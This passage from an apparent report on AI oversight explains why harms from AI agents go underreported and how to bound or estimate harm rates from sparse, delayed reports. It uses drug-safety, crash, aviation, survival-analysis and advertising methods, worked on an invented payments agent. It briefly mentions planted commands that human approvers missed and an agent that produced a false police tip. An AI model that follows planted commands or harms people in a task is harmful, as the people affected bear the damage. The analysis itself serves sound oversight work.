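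Among the registry's records in which a generative AI system acted, actual harm occurred in 8% of those involving agents that needed approval and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. This gap may come largely from how people found the cases, since the group that needed approval contains only one attack in the wild and one safety failure, compared with 33 such records in the fully autonomous group. Kumar and colleagues rightly warn against reading the gap as an effect of autonomy, because the registry has no figures for how many agents of each kind were in use.

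The registry also cannot show how many cases are missing. Its compilers found 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, but they note that their sources overlap and are not random samples. Methods that estimate missing cases from the overlap between lists need to account for dependence between those lists.

### Fields that have measured underreporting

To measure underreporting, researchers need a way to find harms that doesn't depend on the reporting system. Drug safety has the longest record of such work. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Such studies typically look for adverse reactions more thoroughly, such as by searching patients' records, and then count how many were reported to the official scheme. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported to it, and the middle half of the studies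 ranged from 82% to 98%.

The 94% figure somewhat overstates the loss of useful information, since many schemes don't need a report of every mild, familiar side effect. But in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85%.

In toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction usually caused by a drug, large areas of skin detach and many patients die. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann et al., 2004) compared cases treated in Canada with reports to the national drug-safety programme and found that only 4% had been reported. The illness is hard to miss, so the reporting must have failed after doctors recognised it. An organisation therefore can't assume that it will hear about an agent's worst harms just because they are obvious.

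People report road crashes more often. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Blincoe et al., 2023) estimates that US police never learn of about 60% of crashes that damage only property, or of 32% of crashes that injure someone. The estimates draw on a telephone survey that asked people about their own crashes, including unreported ones. For crashes, severity does make a report more likely, perhaps because an injury brings in ambulances and insurers.

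At the other extreme, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

The table applies these rates to the invented payments agent after every report has arrived, so delay does not affect the figures. The agent's true harm rate is 0.5%, and the company's limit is 0.2%.

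| Kind of harm | Share reported | Harm rate the company would record | True harm rate that would just reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 4% | 0.02% | 5% |
| Adverse drug reactions, median study | 6% | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| Invented payments agent | 30% | 0.15% | 0.67% |
| US crashes with property damage only | 40% | 0.20% | 0.5% |
| US crashes with injuries | 68% | 0.34% | 0.29% |
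| Wildlife collisions with aircraft | 91% | 0.46% | 0.22% |

If people report fewer than 40% of harms, this agent will on average pass the gate however long the company waits. If reporting were as low as in the median drug study, an agent that harmed one customer in every 31 payments would also pass. Only reporting as good as aviation's would keep the company's actual limit close to its written limit.

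The best row to use as a guide depends on the agent. For the systems that renew prescriptions in Utah, the drug figures are an obvious starting point, because the harms are adverse drug reactions and the state relies on somebody to report them. For payments, the road crash figures are probably a closer match, since the victim loses money and has a statement to check. These are only analogies, so an organisation that borrows a rate from another field should test its gate with a wide range of values.

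Judging by the aviation figure, letting more people report is one practical way to raise the rate. If a customer, the payee and a member of the company's staff each have an independent 30% chance of reporting a harmful payment, the chance of at least one report rises to about 66%. The real gain would be smaller, because a harm that one person cannot see is often invisible to the others too.

### Why harms go unreported

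Some victims never notice. The Philadelphia police had a complete copy of the false tip and still didn't know about it. Agents make this worse because they act for people who are busy with something else. A customer who types in a payment may remember the amount, but one whose agent made the payment has no memory to compare with the statement. Nobody seems to have measured how often people notice an agent's mistakes in ordinary use. Anthropic's paid testers missed most planted commands even though they were shown each one to approve, and customers who aren't looking for errors may well do worse.

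Other victims notice the harm but don't know that an agent caused it. The tip in Philadelphia read like a message from a witness. If it had reached a detective who spent a day on it, the police would probably have blamed a mistaken or dishonest member of the public. This cause of underreporting is rare in drug safety, where patients usually know that they have taken a drug. The conditions for it are common among agents, since most of those that Staufer and colleagues studied had no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI. There is no published estimate of how many reports it prevents.

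Even people who know that an agent was involved may be unable to show that it caused the harm. Kumar and colleagues marked the AI system's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records (23%), even though those cases had a published source and two human reviewers. A customer with a bank statement and a support number has much less evidence, so doubtful cases are probably more common among harms that never become public.

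Reporting an error also takes effort, and many people would get nothing in return. Someone who has paid a bill twice can expect a refund, but someone whose agent missed a discount or paid a bill a few days early has much less to gain by complaining. If the agent mistakenly refunds a customer twice, the customer has a reason to keep quiet. The company's record would therefore consist mostly of errors that customers can get money back for.

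The people best placed to report an agent's mistake may fear being blamed for it. An engineer who gave a coding agent access to a live database, or a clerk who approved a bad payment, has a reason to fix the problem quietly. Wei and Heim note that a voluntary system run by a regulator would fail if the prospect of fines deterred people from reporting, and that few systems manage to serve both learning and accountability. Gates can also discourage reporting, since a report may lead to a team's agent losing autonomy. How often people withhold reports about agents for these reasons is unknown.

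Developers are in a similar position. Anthropic searched its logs, told the police what it had found and was publicly criticised for taking too long. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and avoided that criticism. An organisation choosing between two agents should therefore ask each developer how it looks for incidents, and how often, before assuming that the agent with the shorter list of incidents is safer.

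## How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose nobody has reported any harm from the payments agent after four weeks. The expected number of reports is 2.2, so the agent had about an 11% chance of receiving none. A clean record puts an upper limit on how high the harm rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The limit is much looser than you would expect from the number of actions, because many of them have had little chance to produce a report.

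### The rule of three

Start with the ideal case, in which the company hears of every harm at once. If each action has the same chance *p* of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of *n* harmless actions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

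Two of Utah's prescribing pilots have 250 cases in their first stage and 1,250 in their first two stages combined. If every case is clean, the bound is 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after the second. So even a clean record through both stages would not quite show that an agent met the payments company's limit of 0.2%.

Legion's pass marks don't require a perfect score. For a record with some failures, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer drops to 5%. A formula for this appears in a 2016 study of self-driving cars by two RAND Corporation researchers, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*:

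**confidence = 1 − the sum, for i from 0 to k, of [n! ÷ (i! (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)**

Here *k* is the number of failures. Agreement above 98% on 250 cases allows up to four disagreements. Four disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 3.6%, which is three times the bound for a clean record. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 cases are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.6%.

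The 95% describes the test, not the chance that this particular agent is safe. If a company tested 100 agents whose harm rates were all just above its limit, about five would pass.

### Replacing actions with effective exposure

When a medical trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For similar reasons, regulators tell drug companies not to use the rate of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators recommend the rule of three instead, even though it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

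The same questions apply to an agent. An action of age *a* has produced a report by today with probability *p* × *r* × *F*(*a*), where *F*(*a*) is the share of eventual reports that arrive by that age. Multiplying the chances of no report across all the actions gives approximately e^(−p × E), where *E* is the effective exposure, the sum of *r* × *F*(*a*). Setting this equal to 5% gives:

**95% upper bound on the harm rate ≈ 3 ÷ effective exposure**

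If the company simply counted its 4,000 actions, the bound would be 0.075% and the agent would pass easily. But the effective exposure is only 441, so the real bound is 0.68%. The agent's true rate of 0.5% is below the real bound but nearly seven times the 0.075% bound.

To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the company needs an effective exposure of 1,500 with no reports. At a reporting probability of 30%, that means 5,000 actions old enough for every report to have arrived. If the agent keeps working while reports come in, effective exposure reaches 1,500 after about eight and a half weeks. A company that counted actions instead would stop at 1,500 actions, after a week and a half.

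This calculation treats *r* and the delay curve as known, although the company has to estimate both. If *r* were 6%, as in the median study of drug reactions, the company would need 25,000 fully matured actions. It should therefore use the lowest value of *r* that it finds credible.

A gate this strict also blocks good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of reaching an effective exposure of 1,500 without a report. If the company allowed one report and raised the required exposure to about 2,370, which takes nearly 12 weeks, the same agent would pass 31% of the time. To be reasonably sure of passing, an agent has to be much safer than the limit, or the company has to wait much longer.

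### When harms come in clusters

Both versions of the rule assume that harms are independent. But an agent's mistakes often share a cause, such as an out-of-date bank account in a supplier's record. When they do, a clean run of *n* actions is weaker evidence than *n* independent actions would be.

Suppose the 4,000 payments went to 200 suppliers, 20 payments each, spread evenly over the four weeks. In the extreme case, the agent gets either all of a supplier's payments wrong or none, so the company has tested 200 suppliers and the other 3,800 payments were repeats. The repeats still make a fault more likely to be reported, because 20 harmful payments give 20 chances of a report. If customers report independently, by week four the company would have heard about roughly 91% of the suppliers whose payments were wrong. Its effective exposure is therefore about 181 suppliers, and the bound is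 about 1.7%, compared with 0.68% if the payments were independent.

Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models software in which one failure changes the chance that the next run fails. If each failure had a 90% chance of being followed by another, failures would come in streaks of ten on average. A long clean record mostly shows that streaks rarely start, so the upper bound on the failure rate would be about ten times higher than the rule of three gives.

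The remedy is to count the units that can fail independently. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that do office-style work on a computer, derives many of its test cases from the same 76 tasks. It calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks, each with all of its cases, so that 20 variations on one task don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. The payments company could do the same with suppliers or types of invoice. It should be especially careful about pooling the records of several copies of one agent, because they run on the same model and are likely to have the same faults.

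### The road-mileage calculation

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

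More frequent harms are much easier to test for. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. But to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a mailing-list discussion. He asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, which is a different question from looking back on a large fleet's record.

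Jones is right that scale produces evidence quickly, and software agents are easier to copy than cars. But Strigini's distinction matters more for gating autonomy, because a company that launches 1,000 copies of an agent to collect evidence has already exposed customers to the risk the evidence was supposed to rule out.

The cars have since driven almost that far. Waymo's figures for five urban areas total about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also calculates that they avoided 841 injury crashes, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

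This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because the 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths and no change in the car or its driving conditions. Most of the miles also came from a service already open to the public, as we would expect from Strigini's argument.

People almost always notice and record road deaths. Most of the harms an AI agent causes are harder to see, so the agent would need more actions than a car needs miles to support the same bound.

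### What a prior belief can add

Before an agent has any record, the company already knows something about it from testing it, reading about similar agents and limiting what it can do. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the record. The company expresses what it knows as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible harm rates, and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives.

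Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a clean record adds when the prior is weak. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has this chance of running for another *t* hours:

**chance of no failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

So a clean record has an even chance of lasting as long again. In the invented example, the effective exposure is 441, so there is an even chance that the next 441 payments, about three days' work, will cause no harm.

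A strong prior helps, but it can introduce unjustified assumptions. Textbook methods require a probability for every possible harm rate, and an analyst who picks a convenient curve may unknowingly determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem of this kind. The assessor believes, with probability θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some very good level ε. The system then completes *n* operations without failure. For any limit *p* above ε, the probability that the failure rate is within the limit is at least:

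**θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]**

The formula comes from the worst case. If the assessor's belief is right, the failure rate is exactly ε, the highest value the belief allows. If it is wrong, the rate is just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The theorem assumes a constant failure rate, independent failures and an assessor who would see every failure. It also requires a small lower limit on the failure rate, which drops out of the formula when there are no failures.

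For cars, Zhao and colleagues set ε at one hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the cars met that level would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they were as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was only 10% confident beforehand would need 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

The same calculation works for the payments agent if effective exposure replaces *n*. Suppose ε is 0.02% and the company wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below its limit of 0.2%.

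| Belief beforehand that the harm rate is 0.02% or less | Effective exposure needed | Weeks without a report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 415 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1,640 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 2,860 | 13.4 |
| None (rule of three) | 1,500 | 8.5 |

A confident company could promote the agent in under four weeks. That would be a mistake here, because the true rate is 0.5%, and the agent has about a one in eight chance of having a clean record by then. If the company used the rule of three instead, the agent's chance of passing would be less than 0.1%. The theorem avoids hidden assumptions about the rest of the prior, but its result still depends on the 90% being justified.

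That 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last *n* products all met their target. With no other knowledge, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. But the company would need an effective exposure of 15,000 to confirm by the rule of three that even one earlier agent had a harm rate of no more than 0.02%. The new agent would also have to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

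Changing the model also weakens the record. Suppose one version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, Zhao and colleagues' method lets them keep all of that evidence. If they are only 99% certain, they need another 19 million miles. At 80%, they need 170 million, which is more than the old version needed starting from zero.

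Extra evidence about the old conditions can't make up for doubt about the new ones. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in its safety only from 84% to 90%, where it levels off. An operator who replaces an agent's model every few months may therefore never gather much evidence about the version in use.

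### Harms too rare for any record

A limit of 0.2% may be tolerable for duplicate payments that the company can refund, but it would be far too high for payments that empty a customer's account. To show that the chance of emptying an account is below one in a million per payment, the company needs an effective exposure of 3 million payments. At 1,000 payments a week, that would take 58 years even if customers reported every case immediately, and 192 years at a reporting probability of 30%.

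Aviation has faced this problem for decades. It usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system would have to run for a billion hours of testing without failure to show a 50% chance of lasting another billion. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western regulators ask for proof that the manufacturer followed good engineering practice, not for a statistical demonstration that the software meets the requirement. The British nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical tests, but the individual systems it assesses usually have less extreme targets.

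A short clean record is still useful because it can make the worst possibilities much less likely. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap per operation is one in 10 million, but allows a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The overall risk is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the one-in-100 possibility. If the system then completed 500 fully observed operations without a mishap, the overall risk would fall to about 7 in a million. The assessor could conclude that the mishap rate was probably not as high as one in 100, but would have almost no evidence about whether the one-in-10-million figure was right.

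Operators can also expand in steps. About 1,000 test flights cannot support a claim about the hundreds of millions of flights an aircraft type may make, but *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that they need only support a claim about the first six months of a small fleet, and that safe operation in those months then supports the next, larger step.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how large each step can be, starting from the probability that the system has no fault that could cause the mishap. If that probability is 92%, a clean record supports 95% confidence of no mishap over five times as much future operation as the record covers. If it is 50%, the same confidence extends over only a fifth as much. With an effective exposure of 441, the payments company could have that confidence for about the next 2,200 payments in the first case and the next 88 in the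 second, which is less than a day's work. Running more copies of the agent would reach these limits sooner, and five copies would make 2,200 payments in about three days.

Good behaviour alone can hardly justify 92% confidence that a language model has no dangerous fault, though we might reach that confidence in an ordinary program that blocks any payment above a fixed sum. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues argue that a simple safety system that can stop a car may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A spending cap, a list of approved payees and a delay during which customers can cancel would all limit the damage the payments agent could do, whatever it decided.

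If no such limit is possible, the action should still require approval, however long the clean record grows. Approvers can miss errors, so the company should test them with planted errors. It can do that in weeks because it knows how many errors it planted.

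## How can the harm rate be estimated before all reports are in?

A company that knows how quickly reports usually arrive can estimate the eventual total from the reports it has so far. By the end of week four, an average of 36.8% of the eventual reports about the payments agent's first 4,000 payments have arrived. That is 2.2 reports on average, so the company should expect 2.2 ÷ 0.368, or about 6, in total.

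The company can do this division only if it knows the 36.8%, and an estimate based on about two reports is very uncertain. The correction also accounts only for delay, so it gives the rate of reported harm, 0.15%, not the true rate of 0.5%.

### Survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, originally death or machine failure. For a gate, the event is a report of harm, and *T* is the time from an action to its report. Most actions have no report when the company checks, so their times are censored. If the company counts these actions as harmless, its estimate will be too low. If it leaves them out, only the harmful ones remain. Survival analysis keeps the censored actions and uses what the company knows about them, such as that no report came in the first three weeks.

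The survival function S(t) is the chance that no report has come by time *t*. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which reports arrive at time *t* for actions that have had none before. In their summary of the theory, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, relate the two as follows:

**h(t) = f(t) ÷ S(t)**

**S(t) = exp(−∫ h(x) dx), integrated from 0 to t**

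Here f(t) is the probability density of *T*, and exp(x) means *e* to the power *x*. If the hazard is a constant λ, then S(t) = exp(−λt) and the mean delay is 1/λ. For the harms that customers eventually report in the payments example, λ is 0.25 per week.

Textbook survival models assume that everyone eventually has the event, which is reasonable for deaths but not for harms. Suppose the company fits a constant hazard to all 4,000 payments. It has observed them for an average of two weeks each, or 8,000 payment-weeks in total, and received 2.2 reports, so the hazard is about 0.00028 per week. This model predicts 57 reports within a year of the payments and eventually a report about every payment, but the real total will be about 6.

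A cure model fixes this by adding a group that never has the event. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and never relapse. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces the standard version to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write it as:

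**S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t)**

Here *p* is the share of cases that will eventually have the event, and S_u is the survival function for those cases only. For an agent, *p* is the chance that anyone will ever report an action, which is the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability. For the payments agent, this is 0.15%. The other 99.85% of payments are either harmless or cause harm that nobody will report, and the model cannot separate the two.

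The survival curve in a cure model falls and then levels off at 1 − *p*, and the height of that plateau is the main evidence for *p*. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show this with data on 261 leukaemia patients from one arm of a trial. The last event (death, relapse or failure of the initial treatment) came after 4.6 years, follow-up continued to 7.3 years, and the curve levelled off at about 33%. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling. A patient who was well at that point might have been cured or about to relapse.

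### Chapelle's model: whether and when

Online advertisers have the same problem with far more data. They want to know how many clicks on an advertisement lead to a purchase or another "conversion", but the delay can be anything from a few milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Chapelle (2014) used one model to predict whether a click will ever lead to a conversion and another to predict when. His method can also work for an agent, with actions in place of clicks and reports of harm in place of conversions.

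The model for "whether" is a logistic regression. It takes features of the action, such as the amount and the type of invoice, and produces a probability *p* between 0 and 1. The model for "when" assumes an exponential delay and uses the features to predict its rate, λ. For each action, the company has observed one of two things, with these likelihoods:

**A report arrived after a delay d: p × λ × exp(−λd)**

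**No report has arrived in the time e since the action: 1 − p + p × exp(−λe)**

The formula for a reported action multiplies the probability that a report ever comes by the probability density of a delay of *d*. The formula for a silent action adds the probability that no report will ever come (1 − p) to the probability that one will come but take longer than *e* (p × exp(−λe)).

For a payment made a moment ago, *e* is zero and the second formula equals 1 for any *p*, so the absence of a report is not evidence about *p*. After many months, exp(−λe) is close to zero and the formula approaches 1 − p, the value it would have if the company knew that no report would ever come. Between these extremes, the absence of a report is partial evidence that *p* is low.

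To fit the model, the company multiplies the likelihoods of all its actions, or equivalently adds their logarithms:

**log-likelihood = sum over reported actions of [log p + log λ − λd] + sum over silent actions of log[1 − p + p × exp(−λe)]**

It then searches for the feature weights that maximize this total, usually with a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. It has to fit both parts together because *p* and λ both appear in the term for silent actions. Two weeks without a report is good evidence of a low *p* if customers usually complain within days, but weak evidence if they take months. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) explains that predictions after fitting need only the model for "whether".

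Yoshikawa and Imai fit their own version in alternating steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation. Starting from a rough guess for both parts, they calculate the chance that a conversion is still to come for each silent case:

**p × exp(−λe) ÷ [1 − p + p × exp(−λe)]**

For the payments agent, this probability is 0.15% for a new payment, 0.055% after four weeks and 0.007% after 12 weeks. They then refit both parts, counting each silent case as that fraction of a conversion, and repeat the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

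If every action has the same small *p* and the company knows λ, the best estimate of *p* is the number of reports divided by the sum of 1 − exp(−λ × age) over all actions. For the payments agent, that is 2.2 ÷ (4,000 × 0.368), or 0.15%, the same answer as the division at the start.

### How much two reports can show

The company will receive a whole number of reports, not 2.2, and the estimate depends heavily on that number. This table assumes that the company knows the delay curve exactly and that harms occur independently.

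| Reports by week four | Chance of this count | Estimated eventual reports | Estimated rate of reported harm | 95% interval for that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.25% |
| 1 | 24% | 2.7 | 0.07% | 0.002% to 0.38% |
| 2 | 27% | 5.4 | 0.14% | 0.02% to 0.49% |
| 3 | 20% | 8.2 | 0.20% | 0.04% to 0.60% |
| 4 | 11% | 10.9 | 0.27% | 0.07% to 0.70% |

With two reports, the upper end of the interval is about 30 times the lower end, and the company's limit of 0.2% lies between them. Dividing by 0.368 makes the estimate right on average, but it also magnifies random error, because each additional report raises the estimated total by 2.7.

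More actions make the interval much narrower. With ten times as many payments and 22 reports, it would be 0.09% to 0.23%. That is still slightly too wide to show that the rate is below 0.2%, even before the company allows for unreported harm.

### Tests on advertising data

Most tests of these models use 60 days of click records published by Criteo, an advertising company. The delays in those records, as given by Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the Prophet*, are long for some purchases and short for most:

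| Time since the click | Share of conversions received |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 60% |
| 7 days | 80% |
| 14 days | 90% |
| 21 days | 95% |
| 30 days | 100% |

The last figure is 100% by definition, because the dataset ignores conversions after 30 days. The first-day share is also somewhat uncertain. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites Chapelle for the claim that more than half of conversions come after 24 hours, but only 40% do in the table. The two figures may describe different samples of Criteo's traffic.

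A single exponential curve fits these delays badly. If 60% of conversions arrived on the first day and the hazard stayed constant, 99.8% would arrive within a week, not 80%. Chapelle's model can fit them better because its hazard rate, λ, varies from click to click, so it mixes fast and slow curves.

Chapelle reported that the model was effective on real traffic logs. Later teams that tested it again got mixed results:

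- Ktena and colleagues, at Twitter, found almost no difference on the Criteo records between Chapelle's model and an ordinary one that made no correction for delay. Their prediction errors, measured by log loss, were 0.3970 and 0.3963 (lower is better). But the ordinary model probably had little to correct, because it learned from the finished records, in which most conversions had already arrived. On Twitter's own data, the same kind of ordinary model improved on a constant guess by 5.5%, and Chapelle's by 10.6%.
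- Yoshikawa and Imai hid all conversions that came after a three-day training period. Across all campaigns, Chapelle's model had a log loss of 0.345, against 0.357 for a model that treated silent clicks as failures. On recent campaigns it did worse, with 0.369 against 0.282. However, their test data also counted late conversions as failures, so a model that correctly predicted a late conversion could lose points for it.
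- Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, simulated a system that has to label each click after one hour. They measured how much of the accuracy lost to delay each method recovered, compared with a model that knew every final outcome. Chapelle's model recovered 17.5%.

None of these tests resembles a gate on rare harm. Li, Sha and colleagues used a version of the Criteo records with 15.6 million clicks, 22.7% of which led to a conversion, so the models could learn from about 3.5 million events. The tests also mostly score predictions about individual clicks, whereas a gate depends mainly on the overall rate. The tests are reasonable evidence that the approach works when events are plentiful, but they don't show that it works with only two events.

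### What later models changed

Several later models drop the exponential assumption. Yoshikawa and Imai build the hazard from overlapping bumps along the time axis, with heights that depend on the features of each click, so the curve can have several peaks. On recent campaigns, their model had the lowest log loss (0.258) of the three they compared. Wang and colleagues divide the delay into days and predict which day a conversion will arrive. These models suit an organisation with thousands of reports. An organisation with only a handful couldn't estimate such a flexible curve and would do better to assume a simple one.

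Other work deals with the need to learn continuously. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe the dilemma: a system that waits for true outcomes learns from old data, and one that doesn't wait learns from wrong labels. Ktena and colleagues label every advertisement as "no click" immediately. If the user clicks later, they add a second copy labelled "click". If 1,000 advertisements lead to 200 clicks, the data will contain 1,000 negatives and 200 positives, so the apparent click rate *b* is 16.7%. They recover the true rate with this formula:

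**true rate = b ÷ (1 − b)**

In a week-long live test, this correction increased revenue per thousand advertising requests by 54% compared with no correction. But it only undoes the double counting and does not forecast clicks still to come. After four weeks, the payments company would have 4,000 negatives and 2.2 positives, and the formula would return 0.055%, the same misleading figure as before the correction. The method would work for an agent that had run at a steady volume for many months, because late reports about old actions would make up for missing reports about new ones, but a newly deployed agent has no old actions.

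Simply waiting also compares well with more elaborate methods. Li, Pan and colleagues found that a model trained on clicks labelled after a well-chosen waiting period performed well on all three of their datasets. Only their own method, which combines predictions for several waiting periods, performed better. An organisation that is able to wait may therefore gain little from a more elaborate model.

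The 2026 model from Li, Sha and colleagues at the video company Kuaishou uses recent clicks to estimate how many conversions come quickly. It separately uses newly arrived conversions, including those from old clicks, to estimate how long the slow ones take. As in the payments calculation, the rate seen so far equals the eventual rate multiplied by the share of conversions that have had time to arrive.

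The model also corrects for changes in volume. Suppose the payments agent's workload doubled every four weeks. Recent payments would then be overrepresented in the reports arriving today, and the average delay in those reports would be about 2.4 weeks, even though the true mean is four. A company that used 2.4 weeks as the mean would overestimate how complete its record was. Li, Sha and colleagues avoid this by weighting each past group of clicks by the number of conversions they expect from it.

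Their model recovered 81.8% of the accuracy lost to delay on the Criteo records. In a live test, scored after the full 30 days, the model's predicted conversions totaled 99.0% of those observed, up from 96.1% with the previous system. The live result is more useful for gating because it concerns the overall rate.

### Completing recent periods from older ones

Insurers have to set aside money for accidents that have happened but nobody has claimed for yet. To estimate how much, actuaries use a reporting triangle, a table that shows how the claims from each past period built up over time. Epidemiologists use similar tables for nowcasting, which uses the case reports received so far to estimate how many people have already fallen ill.

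One company's two reports are too few to fill a triangle, so suppose 50 companies run the invented payments agent and pool their records, which gives 200,000 payments in each four-week period. The table shows the total number of reports received about each period's payments. The records go up to the end of period 4, and the figures in bold are forecasts.

| Payments made in | By the end of that period | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
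|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 110 | 230 | 274 | 291 |
| Period 2 | 104 | 222 | 263 | **279** |
| Period 3 | 118 | 243 | **289** | **307** |
| Period 4 | 165 | **345** | **410** | **436** |

The forecast for the second column uses the three periods for which the first two columns are both known. Total reports for those periods grew from 332 to 695, a factor of 2.09, so the 165 reports about period 4 should grow to about 345. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.19 from the second column to the third, using periods 1 and 2, and 1.06 from the third to the fourth, using period 1 alone.

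The forecast totals for the four periods are 291, 279, 307 and 436, so the latest period is about 50% worse than the first. The reports received so far show a steady decline instead, at 291, 263, 243 and 165. The latest period's forecast rate is 0.22%, above the companies' limit, although the reports received so far amount to only 0.08%. The real totals would be slightly higher than the forecasts, since about 3% of reports in this example arrive after the last column.

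A triangle needs no assumption about the shape of the delay curve, and people without statistical training can check it. But it assumes that reports about new actions will build up in the same way as reports about old ones. If the companies had added a "report a problem" button at the start of period 4, customers might have complained sooner. The 165 reports could then be 55% of an ordinary total of 300, with no increase in harm.

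A change in how people look for events can greatly affect the conclusions drawn from the data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant trial with 48 patients, in which staff followed patients actively for one year and less closely after that. They found little evidence that a cure model was appropriate when they used all the data, but reached the opposite conclusion when they used only the year of active follow-up. An organisation that changes its complaints process should therefore start a new triangle, or at least mark the date of the change.

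### Slow harm can look like rare harm

The most serious weakness of all these methods is that rare harm and slow-to-surface harm can look the same in a short record. For example, a second invented agent does the same amount of work as the payments agent. Customers eventually report 0.75% of its payments, five times as many as for the payments agent, but the reports take 26 weeks on average instead of four. The table shows the expected reports about each agent's first 4,000 payments.

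| Weeks since the start | Payments agent (0.15%, mean delay 4 weeks) | Second agent (0.75%, mean delay 26 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| 26 | 6.0 | 18.1 |
| Eventually | 6 | 30 |

At week four the two records look the same. The delays of the reports already received reveal little about which agent's reports arrive more slowly, because only quick reports have had time to arrive. Their average delay would be 1.1 weeks for the payments agent and 1.3 weeks for the other, a difference of little more than a day. The company has two reports and would need about 165 to detect that difference reliably.

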